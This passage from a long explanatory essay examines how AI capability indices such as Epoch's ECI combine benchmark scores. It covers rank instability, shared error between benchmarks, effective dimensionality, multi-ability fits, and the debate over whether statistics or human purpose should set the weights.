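| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the original order of two near-tied AI models predicted their new order barely better than a coin toss. Even removing half the questions at random swapped between 11% and 35% of near-tied pairs, with the highest rate on WinoGrande, probably because it has the fewest questions.

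Differences between model families explain only part of the effect. In the four benchmarks with an effect, near-tied AI models from the same family also swapped places about 10 percentage points more often than with random questions. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, and a check of 250 pairs of questions found no particular kind of content that explained the differences. When Zheng and Yang adjusted for ability with another method, the excess over random questions fell from 17–29 percentage points to 8–23 but remained in the same four benchmarks.

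A swap doesn't mean the original order was wrong. Zheng and Yang caution that the questions they kept don't make a better benchmark, since a model family may do well on the questions they removed because it has a real skill. The results also come from single benchmarks. An index with dozens of benchmarks has more evidence about each AI model, but leaving out the software benchmarks that favour Claude models is similar to removing those questions, so near-ties in the ECI are probably fragile too.

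Kim, Yoo and colleagues, in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025, revised 2026), changed the mix of subjects instead. They built BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks, with each question labelled by subject and the skill it requires. They drew test sets of 1,000 questions from it in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, and in the same proportions as two existing tests, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. More than half of MixEval's questions concern the humanities and social sciences, compared with about a quarter of Chatbot Arena's. The researchers repeated this process 100 times and ranked 15 open-weight AI models.

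An AI model's accuracy varied across the four mixes by an average of 3.4 percentage points in English and 5 in Korean. Some of this variation would not affect a fitted index, because if a mix has easier questions, every AI model scores higher on it and the fit would give that mix a lower difficulty.

The ranks also changed. Kim and colleagues compared each AI model's ranks under every pair of mixes, a total of 90 comparisons per language, and found statistically significant differences in 53% of them in English and 54% in Korean. But with 100 test sets per mix, even very small shifts can be statistically significant, so many of these AI models may have moved by less than one place on average.

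Leaving out whole subjects had a clearer effect. Switching from a ranking based only on science questions to one based only on art and sports changed the order of 29.5% of the pairs of AI models. Among pairs whose overall accuracy differed by no more than five percentage points, the median overall gap was 1.2 points, but it was 4.7 points when Kim and colleagues averaged the size of the gap in each subject.

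## Benchmarks that measure the same thing

AI models rank differently enough on science questions and sports questions that each set provides evidence the other lacks, but some benchmarks agree much more closely. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.96 between MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in 14 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. The paper calls the two nearly interchangeable and suggests retiring one. However, two benchmarks that agree this closely can both be worth keeping.

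Benchmarks are redundant when they share errors, which here include special talents and badly written prompts as well as luck. The same is true of thermometers. Two accurate thermometers in a garden will agree closely over a year because both follow the temperature, but if their errors are independent, their average is still more accurate than either reading alone. If they hang side by side on a sunny wall, both read too high on the same afternoons, and the second adds almost nothing.

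In the invented example below, the AI models' capabilities have a standard deviation of 15 ECI points. Each of two benchmarks measures capability with a standard error of 3 points.

| Correlation between the errors | Correlation between the two results | Standard error of the average | Independent benchmarks the pair is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 2.9 | 1.05 |

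The correlation between the results hardly changes, even as the second benchmark goes from fully useful to almost useless. The results of two benchmarks can therefore have a correlation of 0.96 without any shared error.

### How many benchmarks a group is worth

The last column comes from a formula for *k* equally noisy benchmarks whose errors all have correlation *r* with one another:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

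If each error has variance τ², the variance of the average is τ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. With n independent benchmarks, it would be τ²/n. Setting these equal and solving for n gives the formula.

Ten benchmarks whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with each other count as much as 3.6 benchmarks with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.5, they count as much as 1.8. For a positive correlation r, the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, so at 0.5 a thousand benchmarks still count as fewer than two. Errors can also be negatively correlated. If one benchmark favours Claude models and another favours Gemini models, their errors partly cancel, and at a correlation of −0.5 the two count as much as four independent benchmarks.

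Epoch AI gives each benchmark in the ECI its own noise, but the equations have no term for errors that benchmarks share. They treat an AI model's scores as independent once its capability is known, so the information from every score is counted in full. Suppose an AI model has eight results, each with a standard error of 4 points. Four come from mathematics benchmarks whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and the other four have independent errors. An index that ignores the correlation gives mathematics half the weight and reports a standard error of 1.4, but the true standard error of that average is 2.1. The four mathematics results carry only as much information as 1.2 independent ones, so the best weighting gives them 23% of the total weight and has a standard error of 1.8. If the mathematics results imply a capability of 170 and the others imply 160, ignoring the correlation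 raises the AI model's score from 162.3 to 165.

Estimating a separate noise level for each benchmark could make the problem worse. Two benchmarks that share errors agree more closely than their precision justifies. The Bayesian fit can't represent shared error, so it will tend to attribute the agreement to capability, estimate less noise on both benchmarks and give them more weight. Epoch's prior on noise should limit this.

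Researchers can look for errors that two benchmarks share by correlating the gaps between their actual and predicted scores across AI models. The predictions come from the same scores, which pushes the correlations down. With seven equally informative benchmarks and independent errors, the average correlation would be −1/6, so even a correlation of zero would hint at some shared error.

### Splitting one benchmark in two

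Ho and colleagues point out that when a score is fitted to whole benchmarks, splitting one into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately in effect doubles its weight, even though no AI model has answered any new questions. Suppose four equally informative benchmarks imply capabilities of 170, 160, 160 and 160, for an average of 162.5. Splitting the first raises the average to 164.

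The doubling follows from least squares, which assumes the same noise on every benchmark. In the Bayesian fit, the effect depends on where the noise comes from. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and noise of 10 percentage points, which is a variance of 100. Of this, 25 comes from luck on individual questions and 75 from differences in a special skill. If the benchmark is split in half, the variance from luck doubles to 50 in each half while the variance from skill stays at 75, for a total of 125. If the fit treats the two halves as independent, they provide 2/125, or 0.016, units of information about the expected score, compared with 0.01 for the whole benchmark, so the split increases the benchmark's weight by 60%.

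The formula for the effective number removes the excess exactly. The halves' errors have a correlation of 75/125, or 0.6, so the two halves together count as 1.25 halves, and 1.25/125 is again 0.01. If all the noise were luck, the split would not create any excess.

FrontierMath's tiers enter the ECI separately. There is a reason for the split, since the tiers measure different ranges of capability well, but skill specific to mathematics probably raises both scores.

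Ho and colleagues suggest collecting results on individual questions and fitting those. Moving a question from one benchmark to another would change nothing, because the fit wouldn't use information about which benchmark each question came from. However, a benchmark's influence would depend heavily on how many questions it has. Errors can also be correlated between questions. If the errors on MMLU's 14,042 questions had a correlation of 0.01, the questions would together provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. A fit to individual questions would therefore need a term for what the questions on one benchmark have in common.

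### Six benchmarks and fewer than two dimensions

Sha and Zhao measure overlap with a quantity they call effective dimensionality. They make a table with a row for each task and a column for each AI model, subtract each task's average, and break the remaining variation into principal components. A principal component is a weighted sum of the task scores. The first accounts for as much of the variation as any such sum can, and each later one accounts for as much as possible of the rest. If σ_i² is the variation along component *i*,

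effective dimensionality = (Σ σ_i²)² / Σ σ_i⁴

This is 1 if a single component accounts for everything, and *K* if *K* components have equal shares.

They applied it to version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 AI models by their average on six benchmarks: BBH, MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA, MuSR (a reasoning test) and IFEval (a test of following instructions). The effective dimensionality was 1.66 out of a possible 6. The first component accounted for 75.6% of the variance, which by itself limits the effective dimensionality to at most 1/0.756², or 1.75. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar pattern in Artificial Analysis' results for 156 AI models on ten benchmarks, where one factor accounted for 75% of the variance and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

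The figure of 1.66 is the six benchmarks' effective dimensionality, not the number of independent measurements they provide. For *k* standardised benchmarks whose scores all have correlation *ρ* with one another, effective dimensionality is k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ²). This resembles the earlier formula, but here *ρ* is the correlation between scores, which includes the effect of the ability they share. Six benchmarks that measured the same capability with independent errors could have a *ρ* of 0.96. Their effective dimensionality would be only 1.07, but they would still provide six independent measurements of that capability. A low effective dimensionality is therefore a fairly good sign when the aim is to measure one skill, though a bad one when the aim is to test six.

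Sha and Zhao also tested how the overlap affects the ranking. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval changed it by 0.30. The ranking without MMLU-Pro had a Kendall correlation (τ) of 0.946 with the original, so about 2.7% of all pairs of AI models swapped places. Nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth, and 1,477 models, nearly a third, moved by more than 100 places.

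These results are hard to reconcile with the advice that either BBH or MMLU-Pro could be dropped without losing information. Even with a rank correlation of 0.96 across 4,576 AI models, a model's ranks on the two benchmarks typically differ by about 370 places. Removing MMLU-Pro also changes the balance of the average, because the two benchmarks together had a third of the nominal weight and BBH alone has a fifth.

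The leader was fragile in another test, in which Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks:

| Random weights | Trials with a different leader |
|---|---|
| Clustered near equal | 12% |
| Moderately varied | 19% |
| Every combination equally likely | 38% |
| Usually very unequal | 63% |

With every combination equally likely, 23 different AI models reached first place. The leader under equal weights ranked only 441st on MATH.

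Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. They ranked the models using every set of four benchmarks, and the τ between these rankings and the full ranking ranged from 0.764 to 0.943. Their conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because, for the random weights, they report how often the leader changed and not how much the whole ranking did. Removing a benchmark is also the same as giving it a weight of zero, so a wide enough range of weights includes every selection of benchmarks.

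The set of four that best reproduced the full ranking was IFEval, BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro, which includes both near-duplicates. This is probably because the full ranking counts the ability they share twice, so a smaller set matches it best by doing the same. A close match with an existing ranking is therefore weak evidence that the smaller set is well balanced.

### How far the overlap depends on the AI models

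The effective dimensionality of the six benchmarks ranged from 1.49 to 2.20 across seven groups of AI models. Sha and Zhao also sorted all the models by average score and examined them 500 at a time. Effective dimensionality was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle and rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The benchmarks therefore overlap less for the strongest models, whose ranks attract the most interest, than for those in the upper middle.

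The correlation between two benchmarks can change sign depending on which AI models are included. MATH and MuSR had a correlation of about 0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 in a subset of 188, which contained a disproportionate number of well-known ones. Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to differences in size between the two groups. But after they adjusted for size, the correlations were still 0.32 and −0.63, so something else about how the 188 were selected must matter too. When two benchmarks have a correlation ρ of −0.64, no weighted sum of their standardised scores with positive weights can correlate above √((1 + ρ)/2), or 0.42, with both.

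They warn that a high correlation doesn't prove two benchmarks test the same skill, since today's AI models may tend to have both skills or neither. They also treat effective dimensionality as an upper bound on the number of abilities when the data are right or wrong answers. In simulations where that number was known, effective dimensionality was 1.5 to 8 times the true number. BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, had the highest effective dimensionality of the 22 benchmarks they compared, about 29 for its main version. Only eight of its components were larger than those in randomly shuffled data, and at most two reappeared reliably when they split the AI models into random halves.

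Topic labels are a poor guide to how much tests overlap. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests whether AI models can call software functions correctly. It has 20 categories, but its effective dimensionality (roughly, the number of independent things it measures) is 1.5. Scores on the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro have an average correlation of 0.95, and the correlation between mathematics and physics is 0.99. On BigCodeBench, 100 tasks using one programming library had an effective dimensionality of about 18, compared with 19 for 100 tasks from seven libraries. Adding topics may therefore do little to make a benchmark more varied.

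### Correlations in Epoch's collection

Benchmarks in Epoch's collection usually agree less closely than BBH and MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations for every pair in a set of 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found medians of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. (Epoch's own description of the analysis gives 15 benchmarks and reverses the last two figures, apparently by mistake.)

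These medians allow a rough estimate of shared error, assuming that the correlation between categories comes entirely from general capability and that all the benchmarks are equally noisy. Capability then accounts for 0.68 of the variance in each benchmark's scores and error for the other 0.32. Benchmarks in the same category share a further 0.11, about a third of the error. Ten benchmarks in one category therefore provide as much evidence of general capability as about 2.4 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above 2.9. A sixth mathematics benchmark would add only about a tenth of an independent one. It could still add a lot to a score for mathematics alone, because the mathematical ability these benchmarks share is part of what that score is supposed to measure.

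The correlation between two benchmarks depends on how widely the AI models vary in capability. Suppose two benchmarks measure capability with independent standard errors of 5 ECI points. If the models' capabilities have a standard deviation of 15 points, the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.9. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the same two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5.

A wide span of release dates inflates correlations in this way, because newer AI models are generally more capable. Epoch gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any benchmark would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only AI models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks. In principle, the rough estimate of shared error avoids this problem, because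 a wider range of capability raises both medians and the effects cancel out.

Some of Epoch's correlations also come from very few AI models, because Epoch included any pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common. With only five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. Epoch also compared each benchmark with the ECI and found a median correlation of 0.90, but some of that agreement is automatic because every benchmark is part of the index.

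### Which ability the single score follows

When benchmarks fall into groups, what a single score measures depends on how many benchmarks come from each group. Suppose an index has eight benchmarks, some on mathematics and some on software. Scores on two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 if they cover the same subject and at 0.4 if they cover different ones. The table shows how closely the first principal component follows each kind of benchmark.

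| Mix | Correlation with each mathematics benchmark | Correlation with each software benchmark | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mathematics, 2 software | 0.90 | 0.58 | 69% |
| 4 of each | 0.79 | 0.79 | 63% |
| 2 mathematics, 6 software | 0.58 | 0.90 | 69% |

Judging by the last column alone, every mix would appear to have a strong general factor, and the most lopsided mixes the strongest. The component gives disproportionate weight to the larger group of benchmarks. In the first row, mathematics makes up 75% of the benchmarks but 88% of the component, measured by squared weights. The ECI's capability isn't a principal component, but any fit with a single ability will tend to favour the larger group in the same way.

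In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for principal components in the data behind the ECI. He kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and AI models with at least eight scores, and filled in each missing score using the five most similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variance. All its listed weights were positive, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. The squares of a component's weights add up to 1, so GPQA Diamond made up 9% of the component and FrontierMath Tier 4 made up 4%.

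The second component had large positive weights on The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37), OSWorld (0.35) and the Factorio Learning Environment (0.33), which all test AI models as agents. It had negative weights on VideoMME (−0.35), VPCT (−0.28) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26), which test video understanding, visual physics and mathematics. To Burnham, a high score suggested that a model was good at agent tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague said the pattern described Claude. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

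This "Claudiness" was only borderline significant when Burnham compared it with components from random data. Filling in missing scores with those of similar AI models also probably hides some of the models' differences, which would make the first component look stronger than it is. But the same pattern appears in Epoch's later scores for single domains, where Claude models usually did better on software than on mathematics.

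An index with more agent tasks would therefore tend to favour Claude models, and one with more vision and mathematics would tend to favour their competitors. Epoch AI aims for a diverse set of benchmarks, but warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own domain. Readers can build their own version of the index with Epoch AI's online tool.

Burnham suggests two reasons for the dominant first component. There may be one deep ability that improves performance on everything, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but under the second explanation the correlation could disappear if developers stopped working on one of the abilities. Burnham considers Claudiness a bit of evidence for the second explanation.

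### Fitting four abilities

A version of the ECI from September 2026 gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. It includes nine groups of humans, from average people to committees of experts, as well as AI models. Most people find ARC-AGI easy and GPQA very hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, and no single ability can produce both. The equation is roughly

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

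where *g* is the score from guessing, *θ₁* to *θ₄* are the abilities, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a₁* to *a₄* are its loadings. Each loading is positive and sets how much the score depends on one ability. The idea is close to a remark in *A benchmark is a sensor* that SWE-Bench Pro is more sensitive to agentic coding than to mathematics, but somewhat sensitive to both. Because the terms add up, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried an equation in which a benchmark requires every ability at once, but that fit didn't converge.

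They named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most exclusively:

| Ability | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI, VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP Chemistry and Biology, GPQA science subsets, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, ARC Challenge, BoolQ |

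The fit has little data for so many unknowns. Only 6% of the table is filled in, so the fit has to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. Repeated runs on the same data at first produced two different sets of abilities, and they still disagreed after the researchers required experts to be at least as good as less skilled people at everything. The runs agreed on one set only after the researchers also assumed that each new release in a family of AI models tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs gave different agentic abilities to the human groups and to 18 older or smaller AI models, though the results for the leading AI models stayed the same. When the researchers fitted three abilities instead of four under the same assumptions, the runs disagreed again.

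The version with four abilities predicted left-out scores far better than a version with one. It raised the total log-probability of those scores by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33. Only about fifty of the scores come from humans, so most of the improvement probably comes from better predictions for AI models. Without the two extra assumptions, the improvement was still roughly 890, but different runs found different abilities. The evidence that one ability is too few is therefore much stronger than the evidence for these particular four.

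The legacy ability is the most doubtful. Nobody has run AI models released after mid-2024 on the eight benchmarks that define it most purely, so its values for recent models come from assumptions. The legacy ability may partly reflect which models were tested on the old benchmarks.

A benchmark can matter much more in a fit with four abilities than in the ECI. If an AI model does far better on ARC-AGI than its other scores predict, the ECI treats the difference as noise, and enough such results reduce ARC-AGI's weight. In the four-ability fit, the same results are evidence of fluid intelligence, which few other benchmarks in the table measure so directly.

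## Whether statistics should set the weights

An unusually good ARC-AGI result is mostly noise to the ECI, but someone who needs an AI model for abstract puzzles would count it as the most useful result in the table. How much a benchmark should count therefore depends on what the score is for. The case for letting a statistical fit decide has three premises:

1. Benchmarks share a common ability.
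2. That ability is what users want to know about.
3. The benchmarks that reveal it most precisely should count most.

If all three are true, information is the right basis for the weights, and designers who choose weights by hand lose precision without any benefit.

### A common ability or a measure of size

The main evidence for the first premise is that AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. But Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general ability these correlations seem to show is largely a proxy for model size. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

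Kearns analyzed how 4,395 AI models from the Open LLM Leaderboard scored on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared. Model size predicted this factor with an R² of 0.47. Kearns then fitted a statistical model that converts scores to log-odds and lets size affect the abilities directly. No single factor dominated in this analysis, and the two largest accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance.

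Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory, but another result in the thesis suggests that the dominant factor broke up because of the change of scale, and that adding size did very little. Converting the scores to log-odds without including size gave 41% and 37%, almost the same split as with size included.

Scores on the subtasks also correlate in ways that size can't explain. When Kearns subtracted the part of each score that size predicts, the average rank correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. In another test, Kearns left out one subtask at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict the top fifth of scores on the missing subtask.

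| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.56 |
| Principal components of the other subtasks | 1.47 |
| Kearns's statistical model | 1.16 |

Scores on other subtasks were far better predictors than size. The advantage of Kearns's method over principal components was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single subtask.

Size is an odd alternative explanation to ability, because if larger AI models are better at most things, size is part of why they are capable, and a capability score should rise with it. The question format is a bigger worry. Every subtask was multiple choice, so part of what they all measure may be skill at multiple-choice tests.

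The evidence therefore supports the first premise fairly well as a claim about correlations, but less well as a claim that only one ability matters, because statistical models that assume several abilities predict missing scores better than those that assume one.

### Predicting results outside the index

Few users care about benchmark questions for their own sake. To support the second premise, a capability score has to predict something outside the index. The best-known test compares the capability score with METR's time horizons. The score had an R² of 0.85, while the median for single benchmarks was 0.62.

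Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the AI models, then tested it on the other 40%. Using GPQA Diamond alone to measure capability gave an R² of 0.75. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench gave negative values, which means that predicting the average for every AI model would have been more accurate. The SWE-bench Verified result is odd, because METR's tasks are also largely about software, and it suggests that these figures can be erratic when there is little data.

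Ho and colleagues left out 20 of the 38 benchmarks because each had fewer than five AI models in common with METR's data. Six single benchmarks did better than the capability score, but each had at most 13 AI models, about half as many as the capability score had. The capability score must therefore have had about 26, which leaves only about ten for the test. If we treat the result as an ordinary squared correlation, ten AI models give a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.96. The median for single benchmarks falls within that interval, so the capability score's lead over it is far from certain. The capability score's clearest advantage is coverage, since it can be used to make a prediction for an AI model that was never tested on GPQA Diamond.

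Time horizons are also not very independent of the index. METR calculates them from AI models' results on a set of tasks, using a similar S-shaped curve, and both measures rise with release date. Evidence from actual work would be more convincing, but it is much messier. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that while time horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers went from a 20% slowdown with AI to a speed-up of perhaps 20%, with many caveats. An engineer could not have predicted either figure from the time horizons.

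### Precise but trivial benchmarks

The third premise seems wrong when we consider a very precise test of something trivial. A defender of statistical weights can reply that the expansion of mercury is a good measure of temperature, even though nobody cares about the expansion itself. If there is only one ability, a trivial benchmark that measures it precisely is better than an important one that measures it badly, even for predicting performance on the important one.

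The reply fails when the important benchmark also depends on a special skill. Suppose one benchmark has thousands of word puzzles and measures general capability with a standard error of 1 ECI point. Another has a few dozen freelance jobs, which require both general capability and a special skill. That skill varies among equally capable AI models with a standard deviation of 6 points, and luck adds an independent error of 5 points. The freelance benchmark therefore measures general capability with a standard error of 7.8 points, so it gets less than 2% of the weight.

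For a client who wants to hire an AI model for freelance jobs, the special skill is part of what the score should measure. The weights that best predict an AI model's freelance ability are completely different:

| How the weights are chosen | Word puzzles | Freelance jobs | Typical error in predicting freelance ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| To measure general capability | 98% | 2% | 6.0 points |
| To predict freelance ability | 40% | 60% | 3.9 points |
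| Equally | 50% | 50% | 3.9 points |

The benchmarks and scores are the same in each row. Statistics can find the best weights once someone has chosen what to predict. The ECI's equation treats everything except general capability as noise, so using it means choosing to predict general capability. In this example, a designer who ignored statistics and weighted the benchmarks equally would serve the client much better.

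### Weights chosen for a purpose

An alternative is to base the weights on what users need. Artificial Analysis does this, for example by giving long office projects 30% of the weight in its index for finance and accounting. A company could go further and use its own spending. If 70% of the work it wants to automate is software and 30% is paperwork, those are reasonable weights for its own index.

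Critics can fairly call such weights arbitrary. Nobody can prove that office projects deserve 30% instead of 25%, and a designer with a favourite AI model could choose weights that put it first. An index meant for everyone also has no single budget on which to base its weights.

Statistical weights also depend on human choices, but those choices are harder to see. Someone decides which benchmarks to include, and adding five mathematics tests shifts the fitted ability towards mathematics without anyone publishing a weight for it. A published weight of 30% is easier to dispute. The nearly identical errors in the last two rows of the table suggest that the exact number may also matter less than critics fear.

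Economic value has its own problems as a basis for weights, although it looks more objective. Wages could be used to estimate what an hour of accounting is worth, but not how well an accounting benchmark represents the job. Lewis considers economic indicators perhaps the least bad summary of AI progress, because people already know why they should care about unemployment or revenue. Even so, the price customers will pay for a better AI model reflects what the improvement is worth to them and is a poor measure of how large it is. Economic effects also arrive too late to be a good early warning.

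Weights chosen for a purpose only work if the benchmarks test what their names suggest. The *ADELE technical blog* describes one way to check this, by rating the abilities each question requires on 18 dimensions. Before setting the weights, a designer could then see whether a supposed test of reasoning, for instance, mostly requires knowledge.

### Whether every point means the same improvement

Lewis has a more basic objection to a general capability score. We can say that AI progress is speeding up only if each point on the scale means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Lewis argues that the ECI's points have equal spacing only because its designers assumed a logistic curve. Under that curve, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise in score from 27% to 50% is one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% is two.

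Replacing the logistic curve with another S-shaped curve on every benchmark would probably change little. Lewis found a correlation of about 0.97 between AI models' ECI scores and their plain ranks, so the graph looks similar even without the spacing between scores. A bigger problem is the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and slope, since there is no obvious reason why chess puzzles and science questions should share one.

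Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the AI models. Suppose four successive record holders have capabilities of 130, 140, 150 and 160. We could relabel these as 130, 135, 150 and 175 and adjust every benchmark's curve to match. Every predicted score would stay the same, but progress would now be accelerating instead of steady.

Relabelling multiplies the information from every benchmark at a given capability by the same factor, so it does not change how much each benchmark counts towards the score of an AI model at that capability. Lewis's objection therefore weakens claims about the pace of progress much more than claims about which benchmarks are most informative about GPT-5.

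Giving every benchmark the same slope would make the units easier to interpret, because one more point of capability would multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every benchmark. But designers would have to discard or rebuild benchmarks until their slopes really matched, and Lewis points out that the result would still measure only how well AI models answer benchmark questions.

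### Benchmarks built for the AI models they measure

The benchmarks also change as AI models do. Designers want benchmarks that separate today's best AI models, so they write new ones with those models in mind and replace them when scores get too high. If progress slowed but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of capability, scores could keep rising as quickly as before. Fitting steeper slopes to the new benchmarks can reveal this, but that again requires assuming that all the curves have the same shape.

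Lewis suspects that something like this contributed to the apparent acceleration in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared alongside many new benchmarks that required reasoning. In the version of the ECI that Lewis examined, benchmarks from 2024 onwards had, on average, slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks. Without the penalty on extreme values that Epoch used at the time, the ratio was about 2.

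The difference between those two ratios could matter a lot. Predicted scores depend on the slope multiplied by the gap between capability and difficulty. If the true ratio is 2 but the fit uses 1.5, the fit must make capability gaps on the new benchmarks a third too wide, relative to those on the old ones, to predict the same scores. Progress would then seem to speed up when the new benchmarks replaced the old ones. Epoch has since replaced the penalty with a prior that pulls slopes towards a typical value, which could have a similar effect where there is little data.

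Lewis doubts that the time horizons independently confirm the acceleration, although they show one at about the same time. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly very short single steps, and most of the rest are longer projects. Progress on the whole set speeds up at roughly the point where AI models can already do the short tasks and further gains come from the long ones. If the long tasks separate AI models more sharply, both measures could have the same flaw, and the close fit between them would be weaker evidence that either is right.

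Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive". The new benchmarks may really be steeper, in which case the fit could be handling them correctly. Older benchmarks may also have low estimated slopes because most of their scores are close to the maximum. Lewis did not refit the index to older and newer benchmarks separately, reasoning that with so little data, noise would probably hide any change in the trend.

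One commenter asked what result would count against the critique, and suggested fitting the index with different curves, scoring each AI model only on benchmarks older than the model, or letting slopes differ between benchmarks that came before and after the model. Lewis replied that the acceleration would probably survive different curves and weaken only slightly if models were scored on older benchmarks, so those results wouldn't settle the matter. But if the acceleration did disappear with a different curve, that would be strong evidence against it.

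Lewis also conceded that a shift towards reasoning might be appropriate. If reasoning matters more to the important abilities of stronger AI models, it makes sense for an index to increasingly measure reasoning. This is a reasonable defence of the ECI, but it depends on a judgement about which abilities are important, and that judgement can't come from the statistical fit.

### When benchmarks disagree

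Weights matter most when benchmarks rank AI models differently. Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured this effect in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They imagined replacing some of the correct answers on each task with random ones. On average, this keeps the models in the same order on that task but shrinks the gaps between them, as a lower nominal weight would. They then searched for the mixture of random answers that changed the overall ranking most.

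They compared this instability with diversity, which is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings look random. SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst mixture swapped 12% of all pairs. An early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst mixture swapped 54%. Across the collections that average scores, the correlation between diversity and the share of swapped pairs was 0.96.

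Part of this is unavoidable, because positive weights can change the overall ranking only if the rankings differ between tasks. The 54% is also a worst case in which some tasks could lose 99% of their weight or more. But even when no task could lose more than half its weight, the worst mixture reversed the order of 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and moved one AI model by about 45 places out of 100. Designers can easily disagree by a factor of two about how much a benchmark should count.

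People sometimes connect this trade-off with Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting. The theorem applies only to indices that combine rankings, with each benchmark treated as a voter. No such index can at once handle every possible set of rankings, preserve any order that all the benchmarks share, avoid letting one benchmark always determine the result, and keep the order of two AI models the same when a third is added. Zhang and Hardt did not prove a similar limit for indices that average scores. Their trade-off is an empirical finding, and it was weaker for collections that combine rankings, with a correlation of 0.61.

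An example adapted from their paper shows how adding a model can change a ranking based on pairwise wins. Three AI models, A, B and C, are tested on nine tasks. They rank A, B, C on four tasks, B, C, A on three, and C, A, B on two. A and B tie with 10 wins each. A fourth model, D, is then added, which loses to B on every task but beats A on three. B now leads A by 19 wins to 16, although neither model's scores have changed.

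In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) respond that real rankings are usually much more consistent than the worst cases the theorem allows for. They ranked small groups of AI models on each of MMLU's 57 subjects, treating metrics such as accuracy and running time as voters. One AI model beat another if it did better on more metrics. This method can produce a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but the rankings were consistent in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

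With an odd number of metrics, circles can't occur if the AI models can be lined up so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. When all the metrics measured accuracy, this condition held for every subject in 99% of the combinations tested. When the metrics included running time or answer length, the figure was only 33%.

The result is mostly consistent with the trade-off. The four accuracy metrics scored the same answers in slightly different ways, so their results could differ only slightly. Majority voting also doesn't remove the problem of weights. Each metric gets one vote, so four nearly identical accuracy metrics can outvote running time and answer length combined.

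When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for an AI model that beats every other one or, if there is none, reporting a shortlist and letting users choose according to their priorities. In a separate test on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, 40 produced a consistent ranking and another 21 had a clear winner. For 18 of the remaining 19, the method could at least shorten the list of candidates.
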